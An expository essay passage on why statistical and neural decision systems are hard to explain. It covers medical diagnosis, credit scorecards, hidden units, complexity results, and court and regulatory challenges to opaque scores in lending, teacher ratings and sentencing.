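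A likelihood ratio also does not explain why a symptom and a disease occur together. Pressing on the abdomen hurts in appendicitis because the inflamed appendix irritates the lining next to it. The ratio of 3 for tenderness would be the same if the two went together only because of how the hospital selected its patients. A doctor who knows the mechanism will expect less tenderness in someone who has just had a strong painkiller, and will not be much reassured if she finds none. The program will use its usual ratio unless someone has given it separate figures for such patients. An association can even suggest the opposite of the true effect, as when a model of pneumonia deaths treated asthma as a sign of lower risk.

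### A balance sheet of evidence

David Spiegelhalter and Robin Knill-Jones offered a reply in 1984, in a paper on decision support in gastroenterology. When the evidence in a model is additive, a program can set it out as a balance sheet, with the findings for a diagnosis on one side and those against it on the other. To turn the multiplication into addition, the program takes the logarithm of each likelihood ratio, which the statistician I. J. Good called the weight of evidence. If the logarithms are to base 2, a weight of +1 doubles the odds and a weight of −1 halves them. The appendicitis example then looks like this:

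| | Findings treated as independent | Pain and tenderness overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds of 1 to 3 | −1.58 | −1.58 |
| Pain in the lower right abdomen | +2.00 | +2.00 |
| Tenderness there | +1.58 | +0.32 |
| Good appetite | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Total | +1.00 | −0.26 |
| Probability of appendicitis | 67% | 45% |

The balance sheet gives a surgeon much of what Davis thought a Bayesian program could not. Each line is a claim about patients, the lines add up to the result, and she can cross one out and recalculate. If she thinks the patient praised the hospital food only to be polite, she can drop the −1.00 for appetite, and the first column then gives odds of 4 to 1. A likelihood ratio taken from hospital records also has an advantage over MYCIN's certainty factors, because it rests on a count of patients, and she can ask how many there were and who they were.

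Card's film shows how useful this can be when findings arrive one at a time. The patient was a 45-year-old man with painless jaundice, six weeks of diarrhoea and, later, severe itching. The early findings raised the probability of cancer. Then Card added that the man was taking Librium, a tranquilliser, and the probability of drug-induced jaundice rose sharply. The final probabilities were 0.985 for drugs, which was the correct diagnosis, and 0.004 for cancer. A doctor following the graph could see which fact had changed the answer and check it with the patient.

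Overlapping evidence also causes trouble in a later graphical balance sheet by David Madigan and colleagues. Lacave and Díez note that the importance of each finding there depends on the order in which the user enters the evidence. In the second column of the table, pain gets its full weight of 2.00 because it comes first, and tenderness gets only the 0.32 that it adds. If the doctor enters tenderness first, it gets 1.58 and pain gets 0.74. The total is the same, but the doctor gets a different answer about which finding mattered more. The model may be entirely correct in both cases, because there is no single correct way to divide evidence that two findings share.

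The links in a Bayesian network at least make the overlap visible. If the network has a link between pain and tenderness, the surgeon can see that its designers did not treat them as independent. In *Probabilistic Expert Systems in Medicine* (1987), Spiegelhalter argued that careful probabilistic methods could meet many of the practical demands that had led builders of medical expert systems to reject such methods. According to Wyatt, an algorithm that Steffen Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter published in 1988 made accurate calculation possible even in networks with many interconnections.

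Explaining the results became harder, however, because evidence in a network can reach a conclusion along several paths. One method in Lacave and Díez's 2002 review replaces the numbers with plus and minus signs, so a program can produce sentences such as "A may cause B" or "B is evidence for A". These are easy to read, but when positive and negative influences meet, the combined sign is often "unknown". That would be the result for the appendicitis patient, who has two findings in favour and one against. Lacave and Díez found that real applications seldom used such methods, and that most expert systems of the day explained their conclusions even less well than MYCIN had.

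### Choosing reasons from a scorecard

A credit scorecard works like the balance sheet, with points in place of weights of evidence. Both are additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each input to get the score. American lenders must by law give reasons for refusing credit, and they can take these from the scorecard as reason codes, which are short standard statements of the factors that lowered an applicant's score. But the lender needs something to compare the applicant's points with before it can say that a factor lowered her score.

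Suppose a lender uses three factors and refuses an applicant who scores 70:

| Factor | Her points | Maximum | Shortfall from maximum | Average | Shortfall from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 15 | 30 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Payment record | 30 | 60 | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| Existing debts | 25 | 40 | 15 | 38 | 13 |
| Total | 70 | 130 | 60 | 93 | 23 |

If the lender measures from the maximum, the main reason is her payment record, on which she lost 30 points. If it measures from the average, the main reason is her existing debts, on which she lost 13. Both calculations are correct and use the same scorecard, but she would respond to one letter by dealing with late payments and to the other by paying down her loans.

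Measuring from the maximum favours whichever factor carries the most points. An applicant with average points on every factor falls short of the maximum by 10 for time in job, 25 for payment record and 2 for debts, so he too would hear that his payment record was the main problem. The refused applicant learns little about her own case from a reason that fits the average applicant equally well. Measuring from the average avoids this, but the lender then has to choose whose average to use, and the average for approved customers may rank the factors differently from the average for everyone who applied.

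Neither method shows what the applicant would have needed to get the loan. If the pass mark is 80, she needed 10 more points and could have gained them on any of the three factors. If it is 90, she needed 20, and only her payment record had that much room for improvement. An additive model makes this easy to work out, because anyone with the scorecard can change one answer and recalculate the total, but a reason code gives only a small part of that information.

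Overlap between factors makes the choice of reasons even less stable. Analysts have long known that models of this kind have a "flat maximum", which means that quite different weights near the best set predict almost equally well. *The flat-maximum effect and generic linear scoring models* considers whether lenders could therefore save money by sharing one generic scorecard. Even if the choice of weights makes little difference to accuracy, it matters a good deal to a refused applicant, because the lender's reasons come from the weights. People with heavy debts also tend to miss payments, so an analyst might be able to move some of the points from debts to payment record without losing much accuracy. The applicant's shortfall of 23 points from the average might then divide into 5 for time in job, 10 for payment record and 8 for debts. Her payment record would become the main reason, even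 though her file and total score had not changed.

In *Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts*, McBurnett (2019) proposes keeping the overlapping factors in the model, where they improve its predictions, but grouping them into broader concepts for the explanation. The grouping uses a statistical method called factor analysis. If debts and missed payments belonged to one concept, the analyst's division of points between them would matter less. However, the reason becomes less specific. An applicant can correct a wrongly recorded payment, but it is harder to know what to do about a concept that combines several entries in her file.

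### Capon's objection to credit scoring

Suppose the lender gives the applicant the whole scorecard. She can check the facts it used and work out what her score would have been if one of them were different. She still cannot find out why time in a job should count. Thomas, in a history of consumer credit modelling, explains that analysts used any information that helped to predict default and did not try to build a causal or explanatory model. If tenants default more often than homeowners, tenants lose points. This may be because rent leaves them with less to spare, or because tenants are younger on average and have less secure jobs. The scorecard gives the same points in either case. It shows that her score would rise if she bought a house, but not whether buying one would make her more likely to repay.

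The marketing scholar Noel Capon objected to this early on. In *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants* (1978), he argued that a points system may be objective and still allow creditors to discriminate arbitrarily against individuals. *Credit Scoring Systems* (1982) critically analyzes these systems and also treats their use as a matter of public policy.

A points system is objective because everyone who gives the same answers gets the same score. But it is arbitrary when an applicant has a good explanation for an answer that lowers her score, because the system doesn't take the explanation into account. Suppose she has been in her job for only six months because she has just qualified as a nurse. A loan officer who believed short tenure was a sign of unreliability would have to consider whether it was one in her case. Likewise, a doctor who knew the reason for MYCIN's tetracycline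 rule could judge when to break it.

The nurse has no such reasoning to dispute, because the points for job tenure are based on how often other borrowers defaulted, not on any belief about why they did. Even if she showed that her tenure was short for a good reason, the default figures for people with short tenure would still be correct. The lender could add a factor for newly qualified nurses if it had enough of them in its files. This might well improve the prediction, but it would only move her into a smaller group whose default rate was no better explained.

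## Why a neural network's steps do not read as reasons

The nurse could not find out why lenders counted time in a job, but a scorecard would at least show her how many points she had lost on it. A neural network with a hidden layer has no such line. People choose what its inputs and output represent, but not what the hidden units between them stand for, and the values of those units make up most of the record of a decision.

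In the usual network, every hidden unit also helps produce every output. Dybowski contrasts this with radial-basis networks, in which each hidden unit responds only to a limited range of cases and most units stay near zero for any one patient. The usual network holds information in patterns across all its hidden units, and each unit takes part in more than one pattern. Researchers call this a distributed representation. A unit might have a high value for young applicants with savings and also for older applicants with debts, so the clerk cannot tell from the value alone which kind of applicant she is looking at.

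The effect of one input in a neural network can also depend on the others. A scorecard might give every homeowner the same ten points. In a network, owning a home can raise one applicant's score and lower another's, so there may be no general answer to whether it counts for or against applicants.

### Two networks that always agree

Two facts are enough to show the problem. Suppose a lender wants to check an application by hand when either the applicant reports a salary or her bank statements show salary payments, but not both. If both or neither are true, the records agree and no check is needed.

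No scorecard that adds up points can select for a check only the applicants who have exactly one of two facts. If an applicant with neither fact scores zero and the threshold for a check is above zero, each fact alone must add enough points to reach the threshold. An applicant with both facts then scores at least twice the threshold, so the lender checks her too.

A network with two hidden units can do it in more than one way. Let s be 1 if the applicant reports a salary and 0 if not, and let p be 1 if her statements show payments and 0 if not. Each unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds its threshold, and 0 if not. All the weights below are +1 or −1.

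The subtracting network takes "at least one" and removes "both":

- "At least one" is 1 if s + p > 0.5.
- "Both" is 1 if s + p > 1.5.
- The output is 1 if "at least one" − "both" > 0.5.

The adding network combines the two kinds of mismatch:

- "Salary only" is 1 if s − p > 0.5.
- "Payments only" is 1 if p − s > 0.5.
- The output is 1 if "salary only" + "payments only" > 0.5.

| s | p | At least one | Both | Subtracting network's output | Salary only | Payments only | Adding network's output |
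|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The networks give the same outputs for all four possible inputs, so nobody could tell them apart by their outputs alone. This is a simple example of Block's argument that systems with identical behaviour can differ in their internal processing.

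The difference matters to an applicant who reports a salary that her statements do not show. The lender might tell her, "We checked your application because you claimed a salary we could not find." That explanation describes a step in the adding network but not in the subtracting network, whose hidden values are the same for her as for someone who forgot to mention a salary.

The difference between the networks also matters to a reviewer who thinks unreported payments are harmless. In the adding network, she can delete the "payments only" unit, and the lender will then check only people who claim a salary without evidence. Deleting a hidden unit from the subtracting network would not achieve this. Without the "both" unit, the lender would also check people whose records agree, and without the "at least one" unit, it would check nobody.

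### Reading the weights

Anyone who has the weights can see which of these two networks a lender is using, because the networks are tiny and their weights were chosen to make the units easy to name. Trained networks rarely have units that are so easy to name.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on the same exactly-one-of-two task. They searched it exhaustively, using the criteria researchers apply when tracing computations inside language models. In one test, they matched the steps of a candidate method for solving the task to groups of hidden units, then changed a hidden value to see whether the output changed as the candidate predicted. They tried two different candidates, and both passed perfectly, each at several places in the network. The test did not single out one account of how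 the network worked, even with every weight available.

Méloux and colleagues chose very small networks so that they could list every possibility, and the result may not carry over unchanged to large ones. They also note that an account can be useful without being the only one, provided it helps people predict or control the network. But a lender with several accounts that pass the same test could give a refused applicant whichever sounds best.

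The two example networks have six weights each. A network with 30 inputs and 20 hidden units has 641 weights and constants. If the inputs are yes-or-no facts, checking what a hidden unit responds to requires testing about 1.1 billion combinations instead of four. A computer can test them all, but a simple name such as "both" is unlikely to describe the results, because each unit adds up 30 weighted inputs and can take any value between 0 and 1.

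Mozer and Smolensky wrote in *Skeletonization* that someone who opens up a network sees only "a big pile of goo". They explain that looking for large weights, the obvious shortcut, can mislead. Several large weights may cancel out. The unit they feed may already be so near its maximum that more input makes little difference, or it may have only weak connections to the output. A unit whose value hardly varies between cases cannot explain why their results differ, however large its weights are.

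One test used a task in which one input was enough to give the right answer every time and another was only weakly related to it. Over 100 training runs, the sufficient input's weight averaged 3.15, about four times the weak input's 0.83. But removing the sufficient input raised the network's error by 5.36, compared with only 0.06 for the weak one. The weights reflected each input's correlation with the answer in the training data rather than how much the network's accuracy depended on it.

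Mozer and Smolensky addressed this by removing the least useful units until a simpler network remained. In one task, a network learned to separate eastbound from westbound toy trains using seven features, although two were enough. Trimming always left one of two pairs of features, either a long car and a triangular load or an open car and white wheels. Either pair gives a readable rule, but the original network had used nearly all seven features, so neither rule describes how it sorted the trains.

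### Smolensky's case against looking for rules

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) argued that people should not expect to find exact rules in such networks. Connectionism studies the mind using networks of simple units. Smolensky distinguished a conceptual level of description, which uses the ideas people consciously apply to a subject, from a subconceptual level, which uses the values of the units. In his view, a concept corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Complete and precise laws generally hold only for the units, so a description in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or only approximately true, much as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

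Smolensky's best-known example began as a suggestion by the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, who proposed finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee. Smolensky pointed out that the remainder would include features such as brown liquid touching porcelain. Starting with a can of coffee would leave a different remainder. These remainders would have a lot in common, but none would represent coffee in every context.

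Smolensky treated each weight in a neural network as a soft constraint, roughly "if this unit is active, that one should be too". MYCIN's rule 95 supports a conclusion by itself whenever its conditions hold, but a soft constraint implies nothing by itself because others can override it. Only the whole set leads to a result. This affects whether anyone can dispute a network's steps one by one. Smolensky held that it is also why people generally cannot trace a network's failure to one part of it.

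Smolensky wrote that science, law and the procedures of organisations benefit from rules in words, because many people can learn them and check whether someone has applied them correctly. His hypothesis was about intuition, such as a native speaker's sense of grammar, and he expected that testing it properly would take at least another decade. A loan applicant needs reasoning that other people can check, but the network computes the decision in the way Smolensky proposed for intuition.

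Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, replied that the real difference was the networks' lack of structure, not the choice of level. Smolensky's units still represented things, they argued, only at a finer grain. A conventional symbol-processing machine can store the expression "A and B", which contains "A" as a part, and apply a general operation that turns any expression "P and Q" into "P". In a network, a unit labelled "A and B" may activate a unit labelled "A", but only because a connection happens to link them. The labels are for human readers, and the network would run the same way with different ones.

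Fodor and Pylyshyn added that spreading a representation over many units does not give it structure, because the parts need not mean anything. They took this lack of structure as evidence against networks as a theory of the mind. Anyone who can think that the doctor trusts the lawyer can also think that the lawyer trusts the doctor. Structured symbols explain why the two abilities go together, whereas a network could be built with only one of them. They thought networks might at most be the machinery on which the brain runs a symbol system.

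Smolensky answered that the objection applied only to networks with a separate unit for each concept. He said distributed patterns do have meaningful parts, though these are approximate and change with context. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, argued that connectionists had already tried many times to build structured representations, so structure could not be the main disagreement.

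The argument was about human minds, and neither side's theory would help a loan applicant much. If Smolensky is right, an account of her score in ordinary terms can only be approximate. If Fodor and Pylyshyn are right, labeling a hidden unit "unreliable borrower" describes the unit without showing that the network reasoned about reliability. A symbol system might not have given her reasons either. Fodor and Pylyshyn note that such a system needs explicit symbols to work on, but that its rules can be built into the hardware without being written down.

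### Early attempts to interpret hidden units

Researchers had already begun to look for meaning in trained networks. In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg published NETtalk, a network with 80 hidden units and more than 18,000 weights that converted English spelling into speech sounds. For each pairing of a letter with a sound, they averaged each hidden unit's values, then grouped the pairings with similar averages. Vowels and consonants fell into separate groups, although nobody had programmed the distinction. Networks trained from different random starting weights ended up with completely different weights but much the same groups.

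A linguist can understand these groups, and their reappearance in separate networks suggests that they were not just an accident of training. But they describe averages over many words and belong to the 80 units together, so they do not show why NETtalk mispronounced one letter in one word. Random changes to the weights reduced performance only gradually. The distributed representation made NETtalk resistant to damage, but it also made it hard to attribute an error to any single weight.

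Paul Gorman and Sejnowski had more success interpreting individual units in 1988. Their networks distinguished sonar echoes from a metal cylinder and from a rock of similar shape, using 208 recorded echoes. The best network classified 90.4% of the held-out echoes correctly, against 82.7% for a method that matched each echo to its nearest known neighbour. By studying the weights leading into the hidden units, Gorman and Sejnowski could identify signal features that the units responded to. This was easier because the inputs were energies in neighbouring frequency bands, so the weights into a unit formed a profile that a sonar specialist could examine as a whole. Weights on an applicant's age, income and debts would not form such a profile, because those inputs have no natural order.

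Small networks on artificial tasks sometimes contain units whose function is easy to name. Mozer and Smolensky trained one to output yes if two particular inputs were on, or if all four inputs were off. One hidden unit came to respond to the general rule and the other to the exception. The reasoning of such a network can almost be reconstructed, but only because someone already knew the rule and could recognise it in the units.

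Doctors usually want to know only which findings mattered most. In *Diagnosing Breast Cancer from FNAs*, Ohno-Machado and Bialek (1998) tested whether they could identify those findings from a network's weights. FNA stands for fine-needle aspiration, a way of drawing cells from a lump. Each sample had a score from 1 to 10 on each of nine features. They trained a network with five hidden units on 460 samples and kept 227 for testing. The network predicted well. Given one cancerous and one benign sample picked at random, it would give the cancerous one the higher output about 98% of the time.

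The researchers measured a feature's importance by squaring the weights connected with it and calculating their share of the total for all weights. Uniformity of cell size had the largest share, at 34%. Mitoses, a measure of how many cells are dividing, had the smallest, at 1.3%. Logistic regression on the same samples gave almost the opposite result. It kept mitoses, with each extra point roughly doubling the odds of cancer, and dropped uniformity of cell size because the other features made it unnecessary. An independent pathologist also considered mitoses particularly important.

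The two rankings partly measure different things. Uniformity of cell size was the best single predictor of the nine and mitoses the worst, so at both extremes the network's weights matched how well a feature predicted on its own. The regression measured what each feature added to the others. As with pain and tenderness, the features overlap, so the regression is not a perfect standard either. But the network's ranking was also unstable. Uniformity of cell shape ranked fourth when averaged over 30 training runs and seventh in the final network. Ohno-Machado and Bialek concluded that the weights were not a consistent guide to a variable's importance and gave researchers no insight into the problem.

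### How hard explanations are to compute

Someone could stop trying to interpret a network's hidden units and ask only about its behaviour, such as what smallest change to an application would reverse the decision. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) analyses how hard it is to answer four such questions for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

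In the table, "easy" means that a computer can always find the answer in time that grows as a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that no method can do this for every model unless some widely held mathematical assumptions, such as P ≠ NP, are false. The terms in brackets are the formal difficulty classes.

| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
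| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Easy | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | Hard (NP-complete) | Easy | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Does this particular set of facts guarantee it? | Easy | Easy | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| If some facts are fixed, how many combinations of the rest give a yes? | Easy | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

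Linear models are mostly easy to explain because each fact contributes separately to the decision. To find the fewest facts that must be reversed to change the decision, the computer ranks them by how much each one supports it and reverses them in that order until the decision changes. This does not work for a network, where reversing one fact can change the effect of another. Barceló and colleagues also show that networks can imitate any logical formula. For example, a unit with a weight of −1 and a constant of 1 performs the logical operation "not", turning 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. A fast method for explaining every network would therefore also solve logical problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

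There is some evidence that finding the smallest change is harder for deeper networks. Under a further assumption about complexity classes and a limit on the size of the weights, it is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

The results support the common belief that networks are harder to explain than trees or linear models, but they do not establish which of the latter two is easier to explain. In practice, a scorecard is easier to explain than the table suggests. It is a linear model whose weights are usually small whole numbers, and Barceló and colleagues prove that the counting question becomes manageable for linear models with such weights.

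These results describe the worst case, and many real models are small. A network with ten yes-or-no inputs has only 1,024 possible cases, so a computer can run them all and answer every question in the table almost at once. But the hidden units would still mean no more to the applicant, as the two networks for checking salaries show. If she reports a salary without payments, changing either fact would reverse the decision, and only the two facts together guarantee it. Those answers are correct for both networks, because the questions concern only inputs and outputs. From them she can learn what she could change, but not which steps led to the check.

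Later proofs show that models built from simple parts can be hard to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) covers models that combine the results of several simpler ones. It shows that a computer can efficiently explain a combination of a few decision trees, but that explaining a combination of even a small fixed number of linear models is intractable. A lender could therefore combine several scorecards that are each easy to explain and end up with a model that is hard to explain. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) shows that additive models can also be hard to explain, depending on the kind of inputs they take.

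*Hard to Explain* (2024) adds that the difficulty depends on which cases an explanation has to cover. Barceló and colleagues treat a set of facts as guaranteeing a decision only if the decision stays the same for every combination of the other facts, including impossible ones such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Leaving out impossible cases would make explanations more relevant to real applicants, but someone would have to specify which cases are realistic, and this can make the computation harder.

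### Secrecy and lack of training

People also call a system opaque when the only obstacle is that its owner keeps it secret. Companies and governments may do this to protect their business or to stop people from gaming the system. In *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished this kind of opacity from two others. One arises because many people cannot read code or mathematics. The other arises because some systems work in a way that does not match human reasoning, which makes them opaque even to a specialist with full access.

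Each kind of opacity needs a different remedy. Lenders could have ended the secrecy around early scorecards by publishing the points. A patient who could not judge the rules in a MYCIN printout needed a doctor's help.

Dybowski described the complaint about neural networks as one about what non-specialists can understand, and remarked that it can trouble mathematically minded people less. Mathematical training helps a person follow the calculation and see how the inputs affect the output, but it does not give meaning to a hidden unit that matches no concept in the subject. Burrell gave the example of a network that recognised handwritten digits without dividing the task into the parts people might expect, such as looking for a horizontal bar or a closed loop.

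## What happened when people challenged a score

People have challenged credit, teaching and criminal-risk scores in American and European courts, and the companies that calculated the scores have usually defended their right to keep the details private. Publishing a model ends the secrecy but does not make its steps easier to understand. Judges seldom treated secrecy and unintelligibility as separate problems, though the facts of each case are enough to distinguish them.

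### The right to reasons for a credit refusal

In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to give refused applicants in the United States a right to the lender's reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now writes the rules under the Act, known as Regulation B. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses her, it must give its specific principal reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. The lender cannot give as its reason only that she did not meet its internal standards or failed to reach the qualifying score.

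In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB cites court rulings and a 1976 Senate report to explain why lenders must give reasons for refusing credit. Lenders who know they will have to explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can correct a mistake or improve their credit. A letter stating that an applicant scored 70 and needed 80 only repeats the refusal as a number, so she can't tell which entry in her file to check.

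One of the rulings the CFPB cites is *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983). The company had refused a man a car loan, telling him that his "credit references are insufficient". He could not tell whether he had too few references or something was wrong with the ones he had. A federal appeals court held that the explanation was inadequate and criticised the company for relying mechanically on a sample checklist. The company only had to write down what had concerned it about his record, which did not require publishing a formula.

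Even a proper notice tells the applicant too little to reconstruct the lender's reasoning. *Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB's official commentary on Regulation B, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. It must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if she cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The commentary also discourages giving more than four reasons. The lender can identify the main ones by comparing her points with either of two averages, and the choice of average can change which reason comes first.

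One of the CFPB's sample letters lists four reasons, including "type of occupation" and "insufficient credit experience". A nurse who receives it can check that the lender recorded her job correctly. She can't learn from it how many points she lost for her job or why nursing counted against her, and she can't work out the decision from the four reasons. The rule helps her find factual errors but gives her little basis for disputing the lender's judgement.

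### Lenders that cannot identify their own reasons

The 2022 circular dealt with lenders whose models are too complex for anyone to accurately identify the reasons for a refusal. The CFPB concluded that lenders have the same duty to explain a refusal whatever technology they use, so they may not use a model that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender also cannot defend itself by arguing that it doesn't understand its own model.

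Publishing the model would not satisfy this duty, because the lender would still owe the applicant a list of factors in plain words.

A year later, in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB addressed how specific those words must be, and said that lenders could not simply tick the nearest item on the sample form. If a model refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague, even if the lender treated her profession as a clue to her future income. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped, it would probably have to name the type of shop or goods, not just "purchasing history". In a real dispute similar to the second example, the Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2008 that CompuCredit had reduced customers' credit partly because they used their cards at places such as pawn shops and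 night clubs.

*AI and Machine Learning-Based Credit Underwriting and Adverse Action Under the ECOA* (Knight, 2020) argued that the duty to give reasons is incompatible with machine learning and that Congress should relax it. A model may use thousands of facts, many with no obvious connection to credit, and Knight doubted that an ordinary applicant would understand an honest list of its reasons. He also thought enforcing the duty would hurt people without a conventional credit history. The CFPB had estimated in 2015 that about 26 million American adults had no credit record. In a study by the data company LexisNexis, conventional scores could not cover 41% of people in historically underserved minority groups, but the company's alternative score covered 81% of them.

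The LexisNexis figures come from a company that sells such scores. They support using more kinds of data, which does not require an opaque model. A lender could add a line for paid telephone bills to a scorecard. Knight's case is stronger if only complex models can make good use of the extra data. But *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, a 2021 review by specialists in lending and law, cites scholars who think opaque models are probably no more accurate than interpretable ones on the tables of facts that lenders mostly use. If they are right, the duty to give reasons does little harm to lenders and applicants.

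The review also describes a problem with enforcing the duty. Two similar models, or one model before and after an update, can produce different reasons for the same applicant. She would have trouble showing that either set was false, because she sees only the letter.

### What still binds American lenders

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with 65 other guidance documents. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives three reasons: the CFPB now wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it needed less guidance because it was cutting back its enforcement, and it did not think companies' reliance on non-binding documents justified keeping them. The CFPB objected that many of the documents went beyond the law, but did not identify any error in the two circulars. It also described the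 withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

The withdrawal did not change the law. In an article for lawyers who represent borrowers, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), an advocacy group, explains that the Act, Regulation B and the official comments all remained in force, and that a court can still adopt the reasoning in a withdrawn circular if the court finds it persuasive. A lender that uses a neural network must still name the principal factors accurately, because nothing in the regulation excuses a lender whose model is too complicated.

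Lenders now have more room to argue about what counts as accurate. In a footnote to its 2022 circular, the CFPB warned that post hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces after the model's output, only approximate the model. Lenders had to be able to check those approximations, and the CFPB thought this might be impossible for some models. The regulation contains no such warning. A lender can now argue that a standard explanation method is good enough, and an applicant who disagrees would have to persuade a court without the regulator's support.

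By April 2, 2026, the CFPB had not restored either circular, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a new "Circular 2026-03" issued that May, but the description is so close to Circular 2022-03 that Liput may have confused the two.

The CFPB changed Regulation B in 2026 but left the rules on refusal notices as they were. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* analyses the new rule, which took effect on July 21. Since 1977, Regulation B had recognised claims against lending practices that are neutral on their face but harm one group more than another, unless the lender had a good business reason that it could not meet as well in a less harmful way. The largest change is that the CFPB now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity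 Act does not cover these claims. A neutral factor that stands in for race or sex still breaks the rule, but only if someone designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage a group.

Under the old rule, people could begin a challenge by comparing how often a lender approved different groups, without knowing how its model worked. A claim of intentional discrimination needs evidence about the people who built or used the model. Training can make a network treat a combination of harmless-looking facts as a substitute for race without anyone intending it, and the federal credit rule might no longer cover such a network at all.

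Other laws still cover some of these cases. The Fair Housing Act allows claims about unequal effects in mortgage lending, and so do the laws of several states. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* mentions a 2025 settlement between Massachusetts and a student lender, partly over AI models that the state said could harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. The courts may also overturn the new federal rule. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), fair-housing groups and two companies asked a court in Washington to cancel it. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) announced another lawsuit, this one in Massachusetts, on October 29.

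*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show a refused customer all the data the AI used, and let her correct it. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes state rules that extend the definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection. A customer who sees all the data can find a wrong entry that was not among the four reasons in her letter, but she can't tell from the data alone what the model did with the correct entries.

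### Houston's teachers

The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers partly by a score called EVAAS, which estimates how much a teacher adds to her pupils' progress. The software company SAS calculated it by comparing the pupils' test results with those its statistical model predicted. The district used low scores as grounds for dismissing teachers. In 2014 the teachers' union and several teachers sued, arguing that the district was putting their jobs at risk without giving them a fair way to contest the scores.

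The district could give a teacher her score and a general description of the method, but not the equations, source code or data-handling rules, because SAS treated these as trade secrets and had not disclosed them to the district either. The district conceded that nobody outside SAS could verify a score, but argued that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to replicate their scores to the last decimal point.

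Judge Stephen Smith ruled in May 2017 that the case could go to trial on this issue. He pointed out that anything from a typing mistake to a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and that teachers had no meaningful way to find out. The district had also told teachers that it would not promptly correct a score even if it found a mistake. SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which would cost money and might change every other teacher's score.

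Smith did not order SAS to publish anything. He reasoned that if a public body bases important job decisions on a secret method that is incompatible with fair procedure, the remedy is to end the policy and let the company keep its secrets. He rejected the teachers' separate claim that the scores were too unreliable for the district to use at all, because the Constitution lets governments use quite blunt tools. The two sides settled that October, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that remained unverified.

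Publishing the model would have largely met the challenge that Smith allowed to proceed. The teachers wanted to reproduce their scores to check that SAS had calculated them correctly. They would have needed the data as well as the code, including other children's records, because each score depended on results across the district. An expert could have examined those records under a confidentiality order.

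Verifying a score would not have shown a teacher why her pupils had made less progress than the model predicted. She might blame a change of textbook or a disruptive class, and the calculation could be correct without showing whether she was right. The settlement did not solve this problem, because a district that found a way to verify the scores could use them again.

### Eric Loomis's sentence

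Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending from a person's criminal record and an interview. Loomis scored high on all three of its risk scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

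Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and that he could not check whether the scores were accurate. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, did not disclose the weights or how it turned the answers into a score. He also argued that a sentence should fit the individual, while the scores described how groups of similar people had behaved.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It accepted the limited disclosure because Loomis had seen the questions and answers in his report and could have corrected them, and because Northpointe's guide explained in general terms what the scores were based on. The sentencing judge had also considered other evidence and said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

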